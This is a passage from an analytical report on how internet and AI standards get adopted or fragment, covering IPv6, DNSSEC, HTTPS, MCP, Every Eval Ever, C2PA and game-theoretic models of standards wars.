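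Address sharing reduced the pressure to move to IPv6. Network address translation (NAT) lets a home router share one public address among many devices. Thaler and Aboba use NAT as their model of incremental deployability, because a household or company can install it without asking anyone and gets the whole benefit itself. NAT is technically untidy and breaks some applications, but it eased the shortage of addresses, which was the main reason to want IPv6. Some internet providers now do the same on a larger scale, putting many customers behind one address.

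IPv6 growth picked up after 2011, as unused IPv4 addresses ran out and buyers began to pay for them. Governments also issued mandates. New networks had the most to gain because they had no old equipment and would have had to buy IPv4 addresses. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives the Indian mobile company Reliance Jio as the leading example. Established providers had already invested in IPv4 and wanted a return on it.

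*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that 50.10% of Google's users reached its services over IPv6 on March 28, 2026, the first time the figure had passed half. It had been 49.56% in June 2025. France was at 73% and India at 72%, but Spain was at 10% and Egypt at 4%. APNIC's worldwide estimate is lower, at 42%. APNIC also gathers data through Google's advertisements, but it weights each country by its number of internet users because the advertisements reach some countries more than others on any given day. The true figure is probably between 42% and 50%.

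IPv6 has neither spread to everyone nor collapsed, although a standard that needs a critical mass of users should do one or the other. Translation between IPv4 and IPv6 is a likely reason, since a provider that stays with IPv4 loses little when its neighbours move. Guérin notes that translation gateways can help or hurt a new technology, and they may have done both for IPv6 by making it safe to adopt early but also safe to delay.

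Engineers disagree on whether IPv6's slow, uneven adoption counts as failure. APNIC argues that networks made sensible commercial decisions for their circumstances and that this pace was to be expected. Guérin lists things the designers might have done differently, such as making IPv6 compatible with IPv4 or charging for IPv4 addresses from the beginning. But APNIC points out that early attempts at a compatible design did not prove workable, and Guérin accepts that penalties on IPv4 could have endangered the young internet, which still had competitors.

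### What gatekeepers can and cannot do

*On incremental deployability* (2018) argues that the first users of a new internet technology usually put in more than they get back, and that institutions can help the technology overcome this barrier. Gatekeepers, which can refuse those who do not follow a standard, are one such institution, but their role differed greatly across the three histories.

| | HTTPS | DNSSEC | IPv6 |
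|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Let's Encrypt's sponsors, website owners | Domain owners, registrars, internet providers | Internet providers, websites, equipment makers |
| Who gained | Visitors, and later owners who avoided warnings | Users whose resolvers check signatures | Networks short of addresses |
| What an early adopter got alone | Full protection for its visitors | Protection for some users, and a risk of outages | Extra cost, until IPv4 addresses became scarce |
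| Which gatekeeper acted | Browser makers | Some national registries; ICANN had not approved automation for .com by August 2026 | None was able to refuse IPv4 |
| Latest measurement | 98.6% of requests by people (2026) | 7% of domains (2025); 0.54% of lookups fully checked (September 2026) | 50.1% of Google's users (March 2026); 42% worldwide by APNIC's estimate (April 2026) |

Chrome's developers waited a long time to use their strongest measures against sites without HTTPS. They began with a label, then changed a default, then offered warnings as an option. They planned to make the warnings standard only after a trial showed that the median user would see fewer than one a week. Thompson and colleagues write that the high level of HTTPS use made stronger measures possible. If Chrome had blocked sites without HTTPS in 2015, its users would have lost access to more than half of the web and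 probably changed browsers.

A resolver operator that refused every domain not signed with DNSSEC would now cut its customers off from about 93% of the world's names. When APNIC's *To DNSSEC or not?* (2023) examined the question, the unsigned names included www.google.com and www.amazon.com. Google would lose half its audience if it turned away IPv4 users. Refusing those who have not adopted a standard works best near the end of adoption, when few people still need the old way. Earlier on, a gatekeeper does better to lower the cost of adoption or reward those who join, as Let's Encrypt's sponsors did.

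A company buying AI models faces the same tradeoff. If only two of eight suppliers publish test results in a common format, a buyer that requires the format excludes the other six. At that stage, free software that fills in the record as the test runs would probably get more laboratories to adopt the format, and the buyer could require it later. A gatekeeper can also slow adoption. ICANN has good reasons for caution, since a mistake in .com would affect far more people than one in a national registry, but owners of .com names must do by hand what the Swiss registry does automatically.

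### Do the success factors predict anything?

Thaler and Aboba already knew the outcomes of their eight cases. They describe the cases as a sample "sufficient to justify the conclusions in the body of this document", which is a poor way to choose cases for testing those conclusions. They also accept that successful protocols may lack some of the success factors and that failed ones may have some. They give no rule for combining the factors, so a reader can explain almost any outcome by stressing whichever factor fits.

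The success factors in Thaler and Aboba's study fit the histories of HTTPS, IPv6 and DNSSEC only loosely. In 2008 HTTPS met a real need, worked for a single site and had free software, yet seven years later it still covered only about 39% of page loads. In hindsight, certificates cost too much, but the factors could not have been used to predict when that would change. IPv6 had almost no use ten years after its first specification, which made it a failure by the study's timetable, but it now reaches about half of users. The study did best on DNSSEC, whose misaligned incentives did point to trouble. APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024) describes both DNSSEC and IPv6 as stuck in long partial adoption, an outcome for which Thaler and Aboba have no category.

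*Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015) later tested the factors on a larger sample by applying data mining to IETF specifications. Among new protocols, the strongest sign of success was making other protocols more useful. For new protocols in the application and transport layers, extensions aimed at security failed most often, which suggests that AI safety standards may also struggle to gain adoption.

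Guérin and colleagues later labelled 251 RFCs as successes or failures and coded features such as whether each faced an established rival. Their model gave IPv6 a 1.5% chance of success. The chance would have been 75% if IPv6 had been compatible with IPv4, had not required changes to other protocols and had not needed adoption across the whole internet. The low figure fits IPv6's long delay but is hard to reconcile with its use by half of Google's users. Guérin also ran the calculation in 2018, when IPv6's struggles were already well known, so it was not a forecast.

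*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) reran the test on the same 251 documents. A model using the original features ranked a random success above a random failure 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its F1 score, another common measure, was 0.762, compared with 0.757 for predicting that every protocol will succeed.

The ranking score rose to 0.84 with extra features for the 155 documents that had enough data. Some of this improvement is suspect because the study started with 177 features, more than it had documents, so some may fit by chance. One of the strongest features was how often other RFCs cited a document in the year after publication. Its designers could not have known this in advance, and it may itself result from early adoption.

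Even so, the statistics support Thaler and Aboba's central point. Documents that only the two ends of a connection had to implement were more likely to succeed, and those that might require changes across the whole internet were less likely to. The factors are therefore more useful for identifying protocols that will struggle than for predicting which will succeed. They are least useful for predicting when a protocol will spread, because the events that ended a stall, such as free certificates or a shortage of addresses, were not features of the protocols.

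A fairer test would record a prediction before anyone knows the outcome. *Quantifying Deployability & Evolvability of Future Internet Architectures via Economic Models* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2018) comes closer. In its model, designs fail because it is difficult to coordinate many separate internet providers. The paper first uses the model to explain what happened to IPv6 and other past designs, then to predict the prospects of named data networking, a proposed architecture in which users request content by name instead of from a particular server. Later measurements could prove that prediction wrong.

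## How AI agent and evaluation formats have spread

Some AI standards already have usable adoption counts, though they are far younger than HTTPS or IPv6. Of the four compared here, one connects AI agents to tools, one records test results, one records where images and videos came from, and one lets companies describe how they manage risk. They differ in whether the people who do the work of adopting them are the people who benefit.

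| Standard | Who does the work | Who gains most | What the published counts measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Makers of AI applications and tools | The same companies | Downloads, listed servers, tool calls |
| Every Eval Ever | Volunteer researchers | Researchers who compare results | Records, models, benchmarks |
| C2PA content credentials | Makers of cameras and software, online platforms | Viewers | Coalition members, labels on test posts |
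| OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima code | AI developers | Governments, buyers and the public | Organisations that submit a report |

### The Model Context Protocol

An AI agent that arranges meetings or fixes software needs access to calendars, databases and code. Without a common protocol, developers have to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application and a tool, so ten applications and 100 tools could need 1,000 connectors. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each application needs one client to send requests and each tool needs one server to answer them, for a total of 110 pieces of software.

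Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Mike Krieger, the company's chief product officer, said MCP began as an internal project to solve a problem Anthropic's own teams faced (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic therefore benefited from it before anyone else adopted it. Application makers could also add MCP without giving up the connectors they already had.

By December 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP, and developers had published more than 10,000 servers. Anthropic's rivals could offer these servers to their own customers as tools without writing a connector for each one. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced a major revision in July, Tina Schuchman of Microsoft said MCP had let the company's Foundry platform grow from dozens of integrations to thousands. Tool makers gained users too, and Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring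 computer systems, said agents now made nearly 20% of its interactive queries. Amazon and Cloudflare sell hosting for the servers. All of these companies have MCP products to promote, but they describe benefits to themselves, which few adopters of a safety standard could do.

GitHub attributes much of the speed of MCP's adoption to its openness. Openness probably helped, since rivals could read the specification and copy the code. But rivals adopted MCP before Anthropic handed it to a foundation in December 2025, so neutral ownership was not a precondition.

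The July 2026 revision broke compatibility with older software, but companies accepted the cost of rewriting theirs because the change made servers cheaper to expand. Previously, some servers had to remember earlier requests, so a user's traffic had to keep returning to the same machine. Now each request carries everything needed to answer it, so any machine can respond.

The same revision tightened security. For example, applications must now check who issued a login code before using it. Supabase, a database company, welcomed a change that lets its tools ask users to confirm queries that would delete data. Protective features like these can spread with a protocol that companies adopt for other reasons, but counts of MCP's growth do not show how many applications have implemented them.

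### What MCP's counts measure

The most widely quoted figure is monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the code packages programmers use to build clients and servers. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) report in *Two Years of MCP Builders* that these rose from more than 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million in the 30 days to November 23, 2026. On July 28 the project had reported close to half a billion, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gave more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. The project's July and November totals cover slightly different sets of kits, but that difference is far too small to explain the growth.

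Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use MCP. Programmers often rebuild software on a fresh machine, and each rebuild can download the package again, so one busy company may account for thousands of downloads. Someone who connects a chatbot to a calendar through the chatbot's settings page downloads nothing. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) could match only 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers to download data, and it treats downloads as a sign of interest rather than use. IT tools made up 90% of those downloads but 80% of the uses recorded by Smithery, a service that also connects users to remote servers. Downloads therefore overstate programmers' share of MCP users.

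Counts of servers in online directories overstate how many are usable. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 17,630 directory entries and found that only 8,656 (49.1%) were valid. The rest were abandoned, placeholders or otherwise unusable. In one directory, MCP Market, only 26.4% were valid. Anyone can publish a server quickly, and nothing removes it when its author stops maintaining it.

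Tool calls come closest to measuring use, because they show agents working through MCP, which downloads and directory listings cannot. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August 2026 reached 98 times their January level, after more than doubling in a month. The foundation gives no absolute number, and the January base may have been small. OpenAI was also expanding ChatGPT's support for MCP. A single request for help preparing for a meeting can set off calls to a calendar, an email account and a document store, so the number of people using MCP probably grew much less than the number of calls.

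### Every Eval Ever

A model's test score depends partly on the software that runs the test. LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, because the tests were run with different evaluation programs. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a schema and a public archive that store results with the details needed to interpret them. The archive keeps both LLaMA scores as valid records, so readers can see why they differ.

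Each record covers one run of one model and has five blocks of information:

1. **Source:** who produced the result, whether that was the model's developer or an outsider, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the result from a document.
2. **Model:** its name, and whether the tester reached it through an online service or ran it locally.
3. **Settings:** choices such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.
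4. **Results:** the scores, their uncertainty, and whether a high score is good or bad.
5. **Individual answers:** an optional file with each question, the model's answer and its score.

Readers need to know whether a higher or lower score is better. A result of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a test of working code. For the two laboratories' prompt injection results from September 2026, this block would mark a low score as good in Anthropic's record and a high score as good in OpenAI's.

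Seven of the nine top-level fields are mandatory: the schema version, a run identifier, the record's creation time, the source, the evaluation software, the model and the results. Contributors may leave out the date of the test and the file of individual answers, as well as the temperature and other settings if they do not know them. These loose requirements let in older results that a stricter schema would exclude, but they also leave many records incomplete.

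Batzner and colleagues consider reformatting logs by hand a large barrier to adoption, so they wrote converters for three common evaluation programs: HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, which the UK's AI Security Institute makes. A converter reads the log the program already produces and copies each item to the matching field. It also translates conventions. For example, if lm-eval-harness marks a score as "higher is better", the converter records "lower is better: no". Volunteers have added converters for public leaderboards, and an automatic check rejects files that lack a mandatory field or have the wrong kind of data in one.

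Researchers have already found the archive useful. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared each answer with the official record. On one benchmark, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the local run produced real answers with low but non-zero scores. An average score alone would not have revealed that fault. Reusing the archive also saves money, as Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating its runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

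### Volunteers and developers

By May 4, 2026, the archive held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The results had arrived in 31 reporting formats. These totals measure how much public data volunteers have gathered. They are weak evidence of whether AI developers have adopted the schema, because a volunteer can convert a published result without the developer's help or knowledge.

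About 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and another 12% from Hugging Face, which hosts models and leaderboards. ByteDance, Google DeepMind and Amazon are together listed as the source of 385 runs, less than 0.2% of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed as sources, although their models appear often in the results.

The count of models is also too high. The list of the 25 most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and another for "Human". *Evaluation Cards*, which builds on the archive, merges different names for the same model and counts 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It also draws on about half as many results, so merging names explains only part of the difference. Other software now depends on these records, though, which is a modest sign of adoption but a better one than the archive's size.

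Volunteers can copy only what others have published. The archive does not record which service or machine ran the model for more than 98% of the runs. *Evaluation Cards* found that at least one setting needed to repeat a test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders' records filled 16.6% of the fields for these settings and the developers' filled none. Some developers may have published the settings in documents that the converters did not read. But developers are the most likely to know the settings, so the missing fields reflect a lack of incentive more than a lack of information.

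If developers filled in the records themselves, the data could be much better, but there would probably be far fewer records. *Evaluation Cards* argues that people have rarely adopted forms they must complete by hand, because the forms duplicate work already done for a model's system card. Developers may also prefer not to make their results easy to compare. Volunteers, by contrast, get data for their own research, and Every Eval Ever offers them co-authorship for significant contributions, which matters much more to academics than to companies.

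According to *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks have a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These are probably the more popular tests, so the rate may not apply to the rest, but the disagreement is still a good reason to distrust a score that nobody else has checked.

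A developer could close many of these gaps by running a converter on its own logs before publishing a system card. This would take little work, and the company would still choose which results to release. Automatic conversion is therefore a more promising way to get developers to fill in records than giving them a new form, though it would not reveal results that a company prefers to keep private.

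### C2PA content credentials

Content credentials, the specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach a signed record, called a manifest, to an image or video. The manifest lists where the file came from, how people edited it and whether AI was involved. The signature ties the manifest to the file, so software can detect later tampering. In October 2023, Leica became the first company to put the system in a consumer camera, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe's editing software now adds credentials, as do several AI image generators.

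A valid credential shows that the record is intact, that it belongs to the file and that a signer on a known trust list vouched for it. C2PA (2025) cautions that it is not a "cure-all for misinformation". For example, a camera could attach a valid credential to a photograph of a staged scene.

A viewer benefits only if every program between the camera and the screen keeps the record. If a camera, an editing program, a publisher's website, a social media platform and a viewer's app each keep it 80% of the time, it reaches the viewer only 33% of the time. Screenshots and most upload systems remove it.

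The coalition has hundreds of members, but wide membership does not ensure that credentials stay with a file. The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that it carried credentials and posted it on eight platforms. None kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video was artificial, according to a copy of the Post's article in the AI Incident Database. The test used only one video, so it cannot show precisely how often platforms keep credentials.

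Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, measured whether platforms label AI-made posts. In its first audit, in October 2025, platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts, or 33%. It repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and found that every platform except Instagram had improved. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, used the results to work out which kinds of data each platform reads.

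| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 | Whose content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | OpenAI and Google, but not Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI and Meta, but not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta images that Instagram caught |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta images that Instagram caught |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Some of Meta's |

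LinkedIn and Pinterest scored the same for different reasons. OpenAI and Google use different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Meta marks its images with an older IPTC field that LinkedIn does not check, although Meta sits on the C2PA steering committee. Instagram, which Meta owns, appears to check that field and ignore C2PA data. The IPTC recommends that AI companies use both methods, which would take them little extra work because both use the same vocabulary for the label.

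A platform can read a file's C2PA credentials, add a label and then discard the credentials, so people who download the file don't get them. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data for internal purposes without displaying it. The March figures therefore measure how often users see a warning, not how often the credentials survive.

Platforms have to change their upload systems and apps, while viewers get most of the benefit. A credential is useful when it is present, but a missing one means almost nothing until nearly all genuine photographs carry credentials. Until then, the system works best over short chains, such as when a photographer sends a file directly to a newspaper's picture editor.

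Hiding a watermark in an image is one way around platforms that don't preserve its credentials. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes how a watermark survives most processing and can point to a stored copy of the lost credentials. OpenAI's products have been recognised as conforming to C2PA, but the company accepts that uploads can strip the credentials, and it pairs them with Google's SynthID watermark for images. With a watermark, platforms don't each need to preserve the credentials, although somebody still has to look for the watermark.

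### The OECD's reporting framework

The Hiroshima reporting framework depends entirely on reports from AI developers. Since February 2025, companies that follow the G7's code of conduct have been able to answer the same questions about how they identify risks, secure their systems and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD's review of the first round, published in September 2025, covered 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

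Those four companies make many of the most capable models, so the framework reached an important part of the industry in its first round, although 20 is a tiny share of all the organisations that develop AI. Companies answer in their own words, so the count includes detailed and vague reports alike. Two companies could both say that they test models for dangerous abilities without revealing that one runs far more demanding tests.

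Participants get some publicity and perhaps a better relationship with governments, but readers get most of the value. The adoption model predicts that adoption of a standard like this will settle at a low level. A first round of 20 is consistent with that prediction but can't confirm it, because one count doesn't show a trend.

Volunteers can make up for missing participants in Every Eval Ever because a researcher can copy a published test score into its schema. They can't document how a company decides whether a model is safe enough to release, because only the company knows that.

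## How standards split

Developers often have to choose between rival standards, and companies can end up with several even when they would all gain from a common one. Simcoe and Watson use a small game to explain how this happens.

Two firms each have their own technology. A firm earns b if it uses its own, perhaps because it collects patent fees or has built products around it. It earns c if both firms use the same technology, because customers value compatibility. The firms choose between the two technologies at the same time, so there are four possible outcomes. In this example, b is 1 and c is 3 for both firms.

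| | Firm 2 uses technology 1 | Firm 2 uses technology 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses technology 1 | Firm 1 earns 4, firm 2 earns 3 | Each earns 1 |
| Firm 1 uses technology 2 | Each earns 0 | Firm 1 earns 3, firm 2 earns 4 |

A firm's c can also be negative, because a company with a large network may lose customers once smaller rivals can connect to it. The kind of split depends on whether each firm's c is positive and whether it outweighs b.

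### Forks

In a *fork*, one firm gains from compatibility and the other loses. The fork is stable if both care more about their own technology than about compatibility. Suppose each firm earns b = 3 from using its own technology, and using the same technology as the other firm adds 1 to firm 1's earnings but reduces firm 2's by 1. Firm 1 earns at least 3 by keeping its own technology and at most 1 by switching. Firm 2 earns at least 2 by keeping its own and at most 0 by switching. So neither switches, and they earn 6 between them, compared with 3 if they shared a technology.

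The operating system Unix forked in this way after AT&T licensed it cheaply and without support. In 1977, programmers at Berkeley began releasing their own version, BSD. Simcoe and Watson think the fork did more good than harm at first, because the Berkeley programmers improved a system that AT&T had almost abandoned.

A fork is contested if compatibility matters more than b. Suppose b is 1, and matching earns firm 1 an extra 3 but costs firm 2 the same amount. When the technologies match, firm 2 wants to change, and when they differ, firm 1 wants to copy, so no pair of choices lasts. In the game's equilibrium, firm 1 copies two times in three, firm 2 keeps its own technology two times in three, and the technologies match 5 times in 9. Firm 1 expects to earn 2 and firm 2 to lose 1. (A footnote in the paper gives payoffs that would come to 1 and −2, but these do not follow from the game.)

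AOL's instant messaging service went through a contested fork in 1999. AOL had nearly the whole market that June, and people joined its network because their friends were on it. In July Microsoft launched MSN Messenger, which could also reach AOL's users. AOL blocked it, Microsoft got around the block, and AOL blocked it again. In Microsoft's *Computer Industry Representatives Call on AOL to Join in Advancing Instant Messaging* (1999), eight companies including Microsoft and Yahoo! complained to AOL of "an unproductive game of cat and mouse" and asked it to support an open standard at the IETF.

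AOL said it favoured an open standard but worried about privacy and security, according to Internet News' *Microsoft Concedes to AOL in Messaging War* (1999). In November Microsoft gave up on connecting to AOL, saying AOL's blocking methods had put users at risk. The chair of the IETF's messaging group said the IETF was "not a police force" and could not make companies use its standard.

It can be hard to tell whether a company dislikes compatibility or just prefers its own technology. Simcoe and Watson suggest watching what it does over time. A company that changes its technology whenever a rival catches up is trying to avoid compatibility. AOL kept changing its service to shut rivals out. It had some reason to worry about security, since Microsoft was connecting to its servers without permission, but it could have dealt with that by agreeing on terms with its rivals.

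Simcoe and Watson credit the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) with helping to end the dispute by attaching a condition to AOL's merger with Time Warner in January 2001. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003) suggests that the condition did less than they claim. It covered only advanced services such as video, so AOL could keep its text messaging closed. AOL's market share had already fallen from 75.3% in March 2000 to 61.5% that December, and it was 58.5% in February 2003. The FCC lifted the condition that summer, though AOL had not connected its network to a rival's.

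By then Microsoft and Yahoo!, which had both signed the 1999 letter, had not connected their services to each other either. They probably wanted compatibility in large part because AOL was ahead. Some companies signed agreements to connect their services from 2003 on, but text messages, social networks and phone apps eventually gave people other ways to chat.

### Fragmentation

In *fragmentation*, both firms gain from a common standard, but each wants its own to win. Suppose firm 2 sticks to its own technology with probability r. If firm 1 also sticks to its own, it earns b for certain and c whenever firm 2 gives way, which averages b + (1 − r)c. If firm 1 gives way, it earns c whenever firm 2 sticks, which averages rc. Firm 1 is undecided only if the two amounts are equal, which happens when

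r = (b + c) / 2c

The same is true for firm 2. With b at 1 and c at 3, each firm sticks to its own technology with probability 2/3. Both stick 4 times in 9, both give way and swap technologies once in 9, and they match only the remaining 4 times in 9. Each expects to earn 2, less than the 3 it would get by agreeing to use the other's technology. The probabilities represent each firm's uncertainty about what the other will do, since real companies do not choose standards at random.

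The game also has two better equilibria, in which both firms use the same technology, so talking should help them coordinate. But agreement gets harder to reach as b grows. When b is 2.5, each firm sticks to its own technology 92% of the time, and they end up with the same one only 15% of the time.

In 1997, modem makers split between two incompatible ways to raise the top speed over ordinary phone lines from 33 kilobits per second to 56. US Robotics sold a version called X2, while Rockwell, Motorola and Lucent backed one called K56Flex. The two worked equally well, but a customer whose internet provider used the other kind got only the old speed. By October just over half of providers had upgraded, with neither version ahead, and the largest providers were still waiting.

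Internet providers may have prolonged the split between the X2 and K56Flex modem standards. In *Coordination vs. Differentiation in a Standards War*, Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2004) studied 2,233 providers, which competed locally because most customers dialled a local number. A provider was less likely to adopt a standard if more of its local competitors had adopted it. One plausible reason is that a customer with an X2 modem had less reason to move to a K56Flex provider. The pattern was weaker once Augereau and colleagues accounted for competitors influencing each other's choices, and they say their view that it delayed a common standard is speculative.

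The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, resolved the split with a single standard, V.90, which combined parts of both versions. According to the ITU's *Agreement reached on 56K Modem standard* (1998), work began in March 1997 and members agreed on the technical details in February 1998, a record time for an ITU modem standard. A software update could make many existing modems compatible with V.90. Sales were strong after the ITU gave final approval in September, although demand for faster connections was rising anyway.

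US Robotics had reason to accept V.90 even though X2 seemed slightly ahead. Its rivals agreed to include much of its patented technology in the standard, so it would no longer depend on licensing Rockwell's, as it had with older modems. In the game, one firm has to give up b to reach an agreement, but V.90 let both sides keep some of it.

A consortium does less to prevent a split if one side runs it. In 1987 AT&T invested in Sun Microsystems, and the two planned a common version of Unix. Their competitors, including IBM and Hewlett-Packard, responded by founding the Open Software Foundation, and AT&T and Sun then formed a consortium of their own. Only one company fully implemented the foundation's system. The two groups joined forces in 1993, when Microsoft and the free system Linux had become a threat to both.

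### Splintering

In *splintering*, many parties choose independently and end up with more variants than anyone wants. Simcoe and Watson model this with three firms. For example, each firm might earn 1 for using its own technology, plus 3 if all three firms use the same one. A firm that switches alone earns nothing, because the other two firms still use different technologies. If two firms switch to the third's technology together, they each earn 3 and the third earns 4. No firm can end the split alone, whereas in the fragmentation game either firm could do so by giving way.

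This result depends on partial agreement being worthless. If matching one other firm were worth 3, each firm would gain by joining another, and the split would start to close. Splintering can still persist if the first firm to switch would lose more than it gains. Suppose b is 4 and each matching firm adds 3. A firm that joined one other would give up 4 to gain 3, so no firm switches first, although under full agreement each firm that switched would get 6.

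Nineteenth-century American railway builders, for example, chose track widths for local traffic, and the country had at least 23 widths in the 1860s. By the 1880s most lines used one of two widths, but where the two met, workers had to move freight from one train to another or change the wheels. In May and June 1886 the Southern railways converted roughly 13,000 miles of track to match the North.

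A cartel of Southern rail and steamship companies organised the conversion. Lines deep in the South had little to gain from it, and the cartel persuaded them by showing that all their neighbours would convert too. It also controlled prices, so its members kept the benefits. Simcoe and Watson cite estimates that the conversion would have cut freight prices by about 10% in a competitive market, though under the cartel they hardly changed. A powerful coordinator can get a divided industry onto one standard, but it may keep most of the gains.

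### When variety is worth keeping

If both firms have the same b, they earn 2b in total by using separate technologies. If they use the same one, one firm gives up its own technology, so they earn b plus both firms' values of c. Separate technologies are therefore better for the two firms together when b is larger than the sum of their values of c.

| b | c for each firm | Total with separate technologies | Total with one technology |
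|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 9 |

In the middle row, one technology is better overall, but the firm that switched to it would earn 2 instead of 3 and so would need compensation of at least 1.

These totals count only the two firms' payoffs. AOL's users would have liked to reach friends on other services, but the payoffs include that benefit only to the extent that it made the companies money. Firms' payoffs from safety reports leave out readers' gains in the same way, and counting those gains makes variety harder to justify.

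Converters let each firm keep its own technology and still get some of c. With b at 1 and c at 3, a free converter that preserves more than five-sixths of c earns the two firms more than a common technology would. Converters often preserve less than that, and they can prolong a split by making it easier to tolerate. In general, Simcoe and Watson consider splintering wasteful when network effects are strong, users want much the same thing, and the cost of switching later is high.

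Software component lists come close to justifying more than one standard. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the parts inside a program, which helps users find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two dominant formats are SPDX, which dates from 2010 and is known for its detail on software licences and origins, and CycloneDX, which dates from 2017 and was designed with security in mind. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, points out that each has the backing of a standards body, ISO/IEC for SPDX and Ecma International for CycloneDX. Formal approval has not ended the rivalry, because their backers could go to different bodies.

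It is also unclear which format is winning. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed 334 organisations for *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026) and found that 44% used CycloneDX and 29% used SPDX. *Wild SBOMs* (2025) also found CycloneDX more common in public code. But *The State of SBOM Tools* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) counted 456 repositories of open-source tools for SPDX and 145 for CycloneDX.

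In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partners published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which tells software makers to choose the format that suits them and recipients to accept any widely used one. Whatever the format, the list should include the same basic facts, such as each component's name, version and licence. This reduces what can be lost in converting between formats, but it does not guarantee smooth conversion. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier test of five SBOM tools that found they did not always work well together.

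Respondents to ENISA's survey asked for standard formats and required fields, but 62% named making the lists of software components complete as a technical challenge, which a single format would not solve by itself. The worse problem with formats may be that 17% of the organisations surveyed had a proprietary format and 11% had no standard format. Moving them to either of the two main formats, SPDX or CycloneDX, would probably do more good than persuading CycloneDX users to switch to SPDX.

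### A merger of agent protocols

One split between protocols for AI agents ended in about five months. IBM launched the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025 so that agents built by different developers could work together. A month later, Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), which did much the same job. In August the ACP team announced that it would stop developing its protocol and contribute its technology to A2A (Blair and Segal, 2025, *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*). Blair led ACP's development at IBM, and Segal worked on A2A at Google.

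In the game, IBM's b was small because ACP was new and IBM had built it mainly for its own BeeAI platform. IBM's c was probably large because A2A already had more than 50 supporting organisations. IBM also got a seat on A2A's technical steering committee, alongside Google, Microsoft and others, and an adapter let agents built with BeeAI work with A2A. The deal resembles US Robotics' bargain over V.90, although IBM gave up its whole protocol. If IBM had waited two years, customers with ACP systems would have made the merger harder.

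More than 150 organisations now support A2A, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes working uses, including one in which Huawei's phone assistant hands tasks to agents inside other apps. The number of supporters is weak evidence of how many organisations use the protocol. A2A connects agents to each other and MCP connects them to tools, so the existence of both does not mean that the field has split.

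### AI safety guidance

Advice on AI safety is much more fragmented than agent protocols are. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), condensed more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports into one framework. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that this fragmentation leaves companies unsure which frameworks to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance.

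Guidance is easier to combine than modem standards because a company can follow two sets of advice if they don't conflict. When there are many sets, companies mainly lose time reading and comparing them. CSET's framework saves them that time because one team does the comparison for everyone. However, the organisations behind the 52 reports can keep revising their own advice without referring to the framework. Unless they or large buyers start using it, companies will have one more document to read. Combining recommendations also does not show which of them make AI systems safer.

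The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that AI governance will remain fragmented because it will take shape where people use AI, such as in banks, drug laboratories and hospitals, whose needs differ. The argument is mainly about laws, but it also applies to some safety standards, since a hospital and a bank have good reasons to test for different failures.

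Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that every AI system should carry a machine-readable label with common measures of bias, energy use and the origins of its data. Without one, they say, companies that operate in several countries have to repeat assessments, which is hardest on small firms. They cite software bills of materials (SBOMs) as a precedent, because government purchasing rules helped make them common. But SBOMs spread in two formats, so their history better supports agreeing on a label's contents than requiring a single file format.

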